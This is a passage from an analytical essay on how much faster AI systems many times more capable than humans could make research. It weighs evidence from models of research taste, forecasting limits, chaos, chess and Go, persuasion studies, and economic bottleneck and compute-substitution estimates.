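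Greenblatt thinks the rank model may be more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AIs have historically taken longer to cross that range than the SD model predicts. Above that range, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. In Go, for example, he expects that we could use as much computing as today's large AI models use to build a program that would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Its effective compute would be three to eight tenfold increases above the amount needed to beat the best human. Under the rank model, it would need nearly seven tenfold increases just to equal the best player from a billion Earths.

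The SD model can't be literally true either. Greenblatt expects human ability to reach a maximum at about seven to nine SDs because brains have physical limits, so no population, however large, would include a person at 11.7 SDs. He treats figures above that range as an extrapolation of whatever makes some people better than others.

### Reasons to expect a constant factor

The main argument for extending the human pattern is that the returns to ability don't visibly flatten at the top of the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite as evidence their survey and the very high salaries that AI companies pay their top researchers. The studies of Olympiad contestants and precocious children also found that extra ability kept helping. It would be a coincidence if returns began to fall at exactly the level of the best person now alive.

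Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the limit for humans is about as far above the greatest geniuses as the geniuses are above their ordinary colleagues. They suggest that the best researcher from 1,000 or a million Earths would have about ten times the taste of today's best. They call this highly speculative, and it doesn't follow if each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by a constant factor f. If today's best researcher is the best of 1,000 and f is 1.56, the best from 1,000 Earths would have about 2.1 times as much taste, and the best from a million Earths about 3.7 times as much. For a tenfold lead, the factor would have to increase beyond the human range.

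A reader of Forethought's paper gave a reason why they might increase. When an AI first becomes the most able mind, it finds many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for anyone before it. A human genius rarely has this advantage, because a few others are usually almost as good and have already solved many of the problems within reach. The AI would be more like the outstanding researcher with only four colleagues, who saved 20 years.

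Forethought's author found the argument interesting and suggested testing it on the very best humans. In a company of 1,000 researchers, a constant factor of 1.56 per SD implies that the best researcher is about 1.4 times as good as the tenth best. A much larger real gap would suggest that being ahead of everyone else brings an extra benefit. The author expected such a test to raise the estimate, but nobody in the discussion had the data. Any extra benefit might be temporary, since the AI and its copies would gradually use up the problems that only they could solve.

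### Objections and the modellers' replies

No data on research exist beyond the human range, and f could be constant within that range but not outside it. Suppose f is 1.56 up to the best researcher, but each further SD adds only 80% as much to the logarithm of taste as the one before. An AI would then have to be 6.7 SDs above the best researcher to reach a taste of 16, rather than the 3.1 SDs needed if f stayed constant. It would never reach 64, because its taste couldn't exceed about 24. A survey of human researchers would give the same answers whether or not f stayed constant beyond the best researcher.

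Greenblatt accepts this. He thinks that returns might start to diminish sharply just above the best human, even though they don't within the human range, and that we should be very uncertain about an AI six SDs better. The AI Futures Model includes a limit on taste, so f falls as the AI approaches that limit. The modellers say a constant factor is a good approximation around the human range. The researcher who summarised the model had asked about an AI nine SDs above the median, which is far outside that range, and had no idea whether its ideas would really be 50 times as good.

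Another difficulty is that AI skills are uneven, so an AI far better than any human at choosing experiments might be mediocre at interpreting them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Direct tests of taste give conflicting results for current models. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But in the TASTE comparison of research proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers far less often than other researchers would. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts, according to Anthropic.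 When both answered the same prompt, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal addressed the question. We can't say how many SDs today's AI has to improve to become 16 or 64 times as capable as a human if we don't know whether it is above or below the median researcher.

A commenter on the AI Futures Model doubted that taste depends mainly on general ability. The commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that this taste goes out of date as their field changes. An AI could absorb all the textbooks and expert interviews at once, but after that it would have to learn from new experiments, as human researchers do. More effective compute would then improve its taste only as fast as it could run experiments and learn from them.

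Greenblatt argues that uneven skills may not hold an AI back much, because it can often reach a goal in several ways. He also suggests measuring progress directly once AIs are passing through the human range. If they take two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, another two years at the same pace would bring an equal gain, which corresponds to a taste of about 16. A further two years would bring it to 64. This method avoids estimating how many SDs each tenfold rise in effective compute adds, but it still assumes that equal steps remain equally valuable.

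METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model more generally, for its complexity. The model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. A complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand.

The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which visitors to its website can change. It argues that writing the guesses down is better than leaving them implicit. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available account of how automated AI research would speed up, but he trusts it less on that question than on when the automation will happen. At the end of 2025, he thought disputes about how to model the speed-up mattered more than evidence about any of the parameters.

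## Whether better thinking stops paying

People already do some tasks as well as possible. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so an AI 64 times as capable could only draw against them. Similarly, if chemists already learn nearly everything there is to learn from an experiment, a more capable AI would learn little more from the same results.

Several writers think that in much of what matters, people are close to the point where better thinking stops helping. Their reasons differ, so evidence against one reason may not weaken another.

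### Chollet's optimum

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to deal with new situations. In posts in March 2026, he argued that this efficiency has an upper limit. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball gets closer to a perfect sphere. He thinks clever people are close to the limit. Machines will have faster processing and perfect recall, but in his view people can get most of these advantages from tools.

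Suppose a chemist learns 80% of what can be learned about a drug from an experiment. A perfect mind would learn only 1.25 times as much from the same result. As with benchmark scores, a multiple of 16 or 64 is possible only if the human learns very little of what is there. So if Chollet is right, an AI could not interpret evidence many times better than a human, although it might still choose more informative experiments.

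Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure the ratio. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* gives the human score as about 85% and describes AI systems as well behind. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. This doesn't refute Chollet, because his ratio measures how much a mind gets out of each piece of experience, and the model had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

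An example from MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes the idea of an optimum clearer. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the reply to an earlier essay of Chollet's. Somebody tosses a coin that may be biased, and we know nothing about the bias beforehand. After M heads and N tails, the best estimate is

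chance of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance of another head. If the coin is merely biased, no mind can do better on average from the same tosses. But suppose the results keep repeating heads, tails, tails. The rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads every time, while a person notices the pattern and soon predicts each toss. Whether people are near the optimum therefore depends on how many useful patterns they miss, as the rule misses this one.

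Chollet's 2017 essay had also argued that if intelligence brought great power, people with the highest IQs would be solving problems that everyone else thought unsolvable. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too alike for this to be strong evidence, since nobody has a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. By the same reasoning, he argued, we could conclude that no human could walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He also warned that having a limit doesn't make a thing harmless, since a supernova's heat is finite but no protective suit would withstand it.

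These replies remove some reasons for thinking the limit is near, but they don't show that it is far away. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) adds that the size of the birth canal, the energy that brains use and the space that their wiring takes up all restrict human intelligence. None of these constraints depends on how much a better mind could learn. Sotala admits that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, and that evolution may still have favored a bit more of it.

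### Irreducible error

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple software to help. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable because the outcomes are partly random, and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

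Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for being certain and wrong. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, then

expected score = 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

A forecaster's expected score, where lower is better, is the sum of an irreducible part and a part due to the forecaster's own error. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of passing its trial and the laboratory's human forecaster says 70%. The human's expected score is 0.34, of which 0.32 is irreducible. A forecaster 16 times closer to the truth would have an expected score of 0.3201, and one 64 times closer would have 0.3200. Both are about 6% better than the human's score.

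However, the 80% depends on what forecasters know. Someone who understood the tumour better might realise that this drug has a 95% chance, and the irreducible part would then be only 0.095. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists worked out the theory, and then became a field with real experts, even though the weather was no more predictable in principle than before.

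According to the same review, people can become experts only in fields with stable regularities, where they get quick, clear feedback on their mistakes. Weather forecasters and chess players have both, but court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't, and long experience does little for their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 15 years studying experts' long-range political forecasts and found them no better than those of people who read the newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They argued that nobody could have forecast the twentieth century, because it would have gone very differently if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

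Over months, though, some people forecast better than others. Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. After a year, the best participants, whom he called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, compared with 0.37 for the rest. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. They reportedly also beat professional analysts with access to secret information.

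So the analysts' error had been well above the minimum, even though forecasting was their job. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07. The two scores are hard to compare because the questions differed from year to year, but even perfect foresight could have lowered the second score by only 0.07.

Sotala expects AI to go further because people can keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how events will unfold, while a computer model can include thousands. But he notes that the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. They weighed the factors more carefully, and rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% made them less accurate.

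### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days, then

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/T)

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1°C and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 6.4°C, which is 64 times as large. The table shows how much it helps to measure more accurately.

| Measurement | Starting error | Useful forecast if errors double every day | Useful forecast if errors double every two days |
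|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1°C | 6 days | 12 days |
| 16 times as precise | 0.00625°C | 10 days | 20 days |
| 64 times as precise | 0.0016°C | 12 days | 24 days |

With measurements 16 times as precise, the error can double four more times before a forecast stops being useful, and with measurements 64 times as precise, it can double six more times. If errors double daily, a forecast that stays useful for 24 days would need measurements about 260,000 times as precise as today's. A forecaster who gains precision by averaging independent readings needs 256 times as many readings for a 16-fold gain and 4,096 times as many for a 64-fold gain.

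The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, concludes that there is a fundamental limit on how intelligent anything can be. Beyond a certain point in the future, forecasts are too uncertain for more computing to improve them.

Better thinking can still improve weather forecasts. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, an AI model trained on about four decades of weather records. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the 1,380 measures its developers compared. Both systems started from much the same observations, so the improvement came from making better use of them.

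Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A doctor can't predict which mutations a tumour will have in three years, but she can scan the patient every two months and change the treatment. Sotala makes a similar point about games, where an expert can't plan a win from the first move but responds to each new position better than a novice. Averages often stay predictable too. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A drug trial depends on an average across patients, so the laboratory can learn whether a drug works without predicting any one patient's outcome.

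### Chess and Go

In games, we can measure how far people are from the best possible play, or at least from play much closer to it than their own. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Nobody has proved the same for chess, but results from the best programs suggest it is true. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues had DeepMind's program AlphaZero play against itself. It drew about 88% of its games with one second per move and about 98% with one minute, so sixty times as much thinking removed most of the wins. Organisers of tournaments between chess engines now start many games from positions that favour one side, because otherwise almost every game would be a draw.

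People were far below this level, despite centuries of study. The best engines are rated at least 600 points higher than any human has ever been. The rating lists for engines and humans are only roughly comparable, but on a single list, a gap that large would mean odds of more than 30 to 1 in the engine's favour.

The gap is even wider in Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, and after three days of playing itself it beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. A larger version reached a rating about 1,450 points above the program that had beaten Lee, which implies odds of roughly 4,000 to 1. MIRI concludes that we can't infer the limits of a skill from the best human, who could never have reinvented the whole art of Go alone. Superhuman programs still make mistakes, though.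 In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games against the program KataGo by using a trick that another program had found.

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap, show how much material can make up for a lack of skill. In 2007 the engine Rybka started each of eight games a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. It drew two games in which it started a pawn down and a third in which it had given up a rook for a knight. It won the fourth, in which Nakamura started with several free moves. In 2020 a later version of Komodo gave up a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

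On the 2016 rating lists, Komodo was more than 500 points above Nakamura, which implies odds of around 20 to 1 in ordinary games. An extra pawn was enough to bring him level, at least over two games. This is a useful warning for a board deciding between more ability and more equipment, because a huge advantage in skill may be worth only a modest amount of material.

The exchange rate isn't fixed. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions for odds games that choose moves people tend to answer badly. These versions have beaten grandmasters after giving up a knight, mostly in fast games. Extra skill can therefore beat a human even from a position that would lose against perfect play.

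Many weaker players are a poor substitute for one stronger player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against thousands of people, who voted on each move after four young players suggested options. Kasparov won. MIRI takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, since they can communicate only through slow speech and writing. But it was only one game, and Kasparov admitted that he had been reading his opponents' discussions.

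Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this. They mention chess as a task where human limitations are severe enough for AI to far outperform people, and think few real tasks are like it. In chess and Go the rules are complete, nothing is hidden and a computer can easily practise millions of times. The games show that long study doesn't necessarily bring people near the limit, but they are weak evidence about elections.

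### Forecasting and persuasion since 2025

Forecasters have tested the prediction about elections and similar events more directly. The website Metaculus runs a cup each season in which people and AI systems forecast the same events. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of several hundred entrants, on about 60 questions. An AI has since won one of the seasonal cups.

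This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but first place doesn't show how large the winner's lead was. With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner needs luck as well as skill. The prediction was also mainly about teams, and the average of many people's forecasts usually beats nearly every individual. To refute the prediction, an AI would have to beat good teams by a clear margin over several seasons. Even a clear margin might be small on the Brier scale, since in the drug trial example a perfect forecaster beat a fairly good one by only 6%.

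The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI systems changed people's minds more than the debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give real money.

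These people were trained, so it is hard to argue that experts are close to the limit of persuasion in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right, because it covered only persuasion against people's own interests, and someone who gives to a good cause may be glad to have done so. The result is also only a multiple of three. Success rates have the same ceiling, so if canvassers already persuade one person in ten, a multiple of 16 is impossible.

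*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, said their predictions about forecasting and persuasion would probably fail. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog paraphrased another reply as saying that every field has had geniuses who seemed to mark the limit of human ability until someone surpassed them. The reader doubted that Narayanan and Kapoor had ever claimed otherwise.

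Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the comparison itself. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. On that view, AI can never outperform humans, because the humans can always use it too. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with that technology.

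### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no random outcomes or measurement errors, so neither irreducible error nor chaos can explain why a problem stays unsolved. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed that had been open for 87 years. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Genewein and colleagues list other recent cases, including a proposed proof, written in a form that a computer can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

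These results count against Chollet's view that people with good tools already have most of a machine's advantages. Mathematicians had computers, libraries and each other, and had still missed answers they could have found. But the results don't show that AI learns more from each example than a mathematician does. A system could find a proof by trying thousands of approaches, each no cleverer than a person's. Its advantage would then be a multiple of speed or number, which wouldn't contradict Chollet's optimum.

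There is no sign that better thinking has stopped helping in mathematics. An AI's chance of solving a particular problem can't exceed 100%, but mathematicians can always pose a harder one.

### Patterns too large for one mind

The economist Noah Smith suggested a similar idea a year before Chollet's posts. He observed that Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would probably recommend a restaurant about as well as any other bright person. Perhaps nobody could do much better. Smith still expects AI to bring large gains in science, because computers can handle far more data at once than people can.

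Smith's main example is language. For decades, researchers tried to describe human language with simple rules and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that other subjects, such as economics or the behaviour of plasmas, have what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated to teach to a student but orderly enough for a machine to use. A group of people can't easily find such a law by dividing up the work, because each member has to put what they notice into words before anyone else can use it.

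Towell makes a similar objection to Chollet's remark about tools. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but think about only around seven at a time, so they won't see a pattern that depends on all 500 together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on hundreds or thousands of parts that all affect each other, and decades of work with supercomputers hadn't produced a generally reliable method before AlphaFold.

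AlphaFold is good evidence that such patterns exist. But it learned from a large collection of protein shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, so its ability to handle more data helped only because the data existed. Language is a less convincing precedent, because people invented it for other people to learn, and a plasma may be much less orderly. Smith offers cloud laws as a possibility, and nobody knows how many subjects have them.

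Some gains from handling data need no exceptional intelligence. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, no single employee knows how the company does it, because the method consists of small tricks spread across a large workforce. An AI that recorded every step in such a factory might collect the tricks and test improvements, even if it were no cleverer than the staff. The cancer laboratory probably has its own tricks, such as how its best technician keeps a difficult cell line alive.

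### The theoretical limit

Genewein and colleagues discuss a mathematical upper limit on intelligence, which they call universal AI. It uses a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, which can be written as

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every task a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more. A task whose description is four bits longer than another's has a sixteenth of the weight, and one six bits longer has a sixty-fourth.

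A hypothetical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every explanation of the world that a computer program could express, initially giving more weight to shorter ones, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes on average from a given amount of data, which is close to what Chollet means by an optimum. A specialist can still beat AIXI at some tasks.

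No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to solve problems that no program can solve. Researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computing, but the simplest ones need enormously more of it for each small improvement. So the limit exists, as Chollet says, but an AI could be stuck far below it for practical reasons.

Nobody can calculate a human's score either, so we can't use the theory to work out how far below AIXI people are. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AIs working together. They expect its eventual level to depend more on how far computing power and algorithms can improve. They also list physical limits that apply to any mind, such as the speed of light and the finite precision of measurements, but say these don't settle whether a superintelligence could, for example,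 cure ageing.

The laboratory could test whether its chemists miss things in experimental data. It could give them and an AI the results of the first half of an old series of experiments, which neither had seen, and ask both to predict the second half. If the AI's predictions were much better, the chemists must have missed something in the data. If the predictions were about equally good, either there was little more to learn from the data or both had missed the same things.

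## Experiments, computing power and other limits on research

Even if the AI wins that test easily, the laboratory still needs chemists to make the compounds the AI suggests, mice to try them on and instruments to measure the results. If the AI does none of this work, seeing more in the data may speed up the drug's development only a little. Jones's model of the marginal returns to intelligence shows how much the rest of the work matters.

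### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into many tasks, which either people or machines carry out. His machines include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. He assumes that people can do every task and machines only some. Progress depends on a kind of average over all the tasks:

progress = c × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a task, and c covers everything else, such as how hard the subject is. The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines how the outputs are averaged. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises the output of one to a million. Progress becomes about 500,000 times as fast if θ is 1, and 1,000 times as fast if θ is 0. If θ is −1, it becomes only twice as fast, because the unimproved task limits progress.

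Besides θ, the result depends on the share of tasks that machines do and on how productive they are at those tasks. Jones gives the laboratory a fixed budget, which it divides between machines and people in whatever way brings the most progress. If the machines become N times as productive at the tasks they already do, then at first

gain = (1 − (1 − N^(−b)) × s)^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

and s is the share of the budget that goes on machines. People account for about two-thirds of research spending in rich countries, so Jones mostly sets s at 1/3. If θ is −1, b is 1/2. For N = 16, N^(−b) is then 1/4, and the gain is 0.75^(−2), or 1.78.

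| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | Machines 16 times as productive | Machines 64 times as productive | Infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 4.00 | No limit |
| −0.5 | 1.96 | 2.37 | 3.38 |
| −1 | 1.78 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| −3 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.72 |

Amdahl's law gives a limit of 1.5 when a third of the work takes no time. Jones's limit is higher, at 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), because his laboratory can also shift its spending. Infinitely productive machines cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people, who then get 1.5 times as much done.

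The multiple of 16 in this formula measures new machines against existing ones, not against people. In Jones's main example, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, and his equations imply that they are already four times as cost-effective as people. An AI 16 times as cost-effective as a person would therefore be four times as cost-effective as the existing machines, so progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

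These figures also assume that every machine improves, but a cleverer AI doesn't make a centrifuge or a building more productive. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the other half stay as they are, the gain is 1.31 for N = 16 and 1.37 for N = 64, and it can't exceed 1.44. Even a gain of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones notes that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as rich.

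### Taking over more tasks

Progress speeds up far more if AI also takes over tasks that people now do. The table applies Jones's formula for this case, with θ = −1. It assumes that AI is, on average, as good at its new tasks as machines are at the old ones.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than today | 16 times as productive | 64 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
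|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 20 | 47 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 36 | 144 | No limit |

Machines that are 16 times as productive and take over half of people's tasks bring more than twice the gain of infinitely productive machines that take over none. In the second case, progress is limited by the tasks people still do, which are all their old ones. Each task that AI takes over removes part of that limit and frees money for the remaining tasks.

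Jones works out what a tenfold acceleration would need, a target he chose because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. With θ at −1, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks before a tenfold gain was possible at all. If it took over 60%, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today, and at 80%, about ten times. By the same formula, machines 16 times as productive would reach the target if AI took over 74% of people's tasks, and machines 64 times as productive would reach it at 63%. With weaker bottlenecks (a θ of −0.5), these shares fall to 63% and 49% respectively.

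The millions of AI geniuses that Amodei imagines wouldn't speed up a field tenfold if people still had to do more than half the tasks. This doesn't quite contradict his forecast for biology, because he expects AI to direct experiments through robots and human assistants as well as analyse the results. It would contradict the forecast only if laboratories couldn't hand over that much of the work.

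The share is hard to measure. An exam mark is an ordinary average, so an AI that does nine tasks perfectly and can't do the tenth scores 90%. But if the tenth task is checking whether a drug is toxic, the laboratory can't use the other nine without a person to do the tenth. Jones therefore recommends testing AI on every task that a particular research goal requires, and combining the scores using the θ for that field.

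The share may also fall after it has risen. Jones cites a discussion of the model by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work. New instruments can create new jobs for people, such as deciding what to look for in ten times as much data.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Most of these results depend on a θ of about −1. Jones takes this value from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that θ was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they estimated θ from differences among the people who did the research, and how a weak colleague affects a team may not be a good guide to how a better machine would affect a laboratory.

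Jones suggests two informal checks for a field where nobody has estimated θ. The first is whether failure at a single step ruins the whole project, as it often does in designing a rocket or a drug. If it does, θ can't be above 0. The second is whether progress sped up enormously when an important task became vastly easier. Computers made matrix inversion much faster, but economics didn't advance at anything like the same rate, so he concludes that θ is well below 0. Similarly, AlphaFold made it much easier to find the shapes of proteins but hasn't, by itself, sped up drug design very much.

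The example from economics is weaker evidence for a negative θ than it looks, because the result also depends on how much of the work was arithmetic. If economists had spent 1% of their budgets on arithmetic, making it ten million times as productive would have raised progress by only about 17% even with θ at 0. The missing gain would be obvious only if they had spent 10%, since progress should then have been five times as fast. The case for a negative θ rests more on the 2019 study and on how easily a single mistake can ruin a project.

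### Computing power in AI research

Almost all AI research tasks happen on computers, and none require experiments on animals or patients. But researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes computing power. The five researchers Forethought interviewed mostly expected computing power to be the main limit once 30 fast copies of each employee supplied 900 times the labour.

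The table gives their estimates. The last three columns show how much sooner experiments would finish for each reason alone.

| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | No bugs in experiments | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs |
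| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

Much of the disagreement is about how well people already use their computing power. One researcher thought that competent people choose experiments almost as well as anyone could, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could learn, even from perfectly chosen experiments. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so more capable researchers could run more of the valuable ones. Researcher 4 expected the gain from more capable researchers to shrink over time, with three years of progress taking about four months but ten years taking three or four years, while Researcher 5 expected the gain to grow.

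Running many small experiments instead of a few large ones would save computing power, but some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

If progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, these answers also imply gains for smaller increases in labour. If 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast, 16 times the labour would make it 1.3 times as fast, and 64 times would make it 1.5 times as fast. If 900 times the labour makes progress 20 times as fast, the gains are 3.4 and 6.2. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and believes they best represent people who expect fast progress. It interviewed them in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

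### Two estimates from the same companies

Instead of asking researchers, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how four AI companies had divided their money between people and computing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024, and come to 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when prices change. If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about 2% more computing per employee. The basic equation is

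ln(computing per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing)

The elasticity σ determines the bottleneck parameter θ through the formula θ = (σ − 1) / σ. If σ is below 1, θ is negative, and a fixed amount of computing power limits how fast research can go. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, so the pace of research has no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu measured the computing that companies used for research and found a σ of 2.58. They then counted experiments instead, assuming that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and found a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

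The same spending figures lead to opposite conclusions because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves and the largest models become ten times as big, an experiment of a fixed size costs half as much, but one that keeps pace with the largest models costs five times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If what they were buying was getting cheaper, they must have been using it in place of people, but if it was getting more expensive, they must have been unable to do without it.

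The gain from extra AI labour depends heavily on σ. If labour and computing have equal weight and a company keeps its computing fixed, a σ of 2.58 means that 16 times as much labour multiplies research effort by about 6.8, and 64 times as much multiplies it by about 23. With a σ of 0, research effort doesn't rise in either case.

Whitfill and Wu give a reason to prefer the estimate based on large experiments. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed greatly. However, the data for large experiments are worse. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing in 2024 as it did on training. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that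 this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The estimate based on raw computing is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing differently lowers it to 0.89, which would imply a ceiling after all. Both estimates also treat all workers as equally able, so they apply better to having 16 times as many researchers than to having researchers who are 16 times as good.

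*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. According to the review, nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about this.

### How better researchers could move the limit

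A ceiling calculated from today's methods may not apply to researchers who can change those methods. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest case for this. It starts from an argument by researchers at Epoch AI, who took a σ of 0.7 (equivalent to a θ of about −0.4) from a study of American factories. The table shows what several values of θ would mean for AI research if labour and computing have equal weight and computing stays fixed.

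| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | 16 times the labour | 64 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 32 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | No limit |

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks θ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The exact value in that range makes only a modest difference for multiples of 16 and 64, but it matters far more for forecasts of what happens after labour has grown 100,000-fold.

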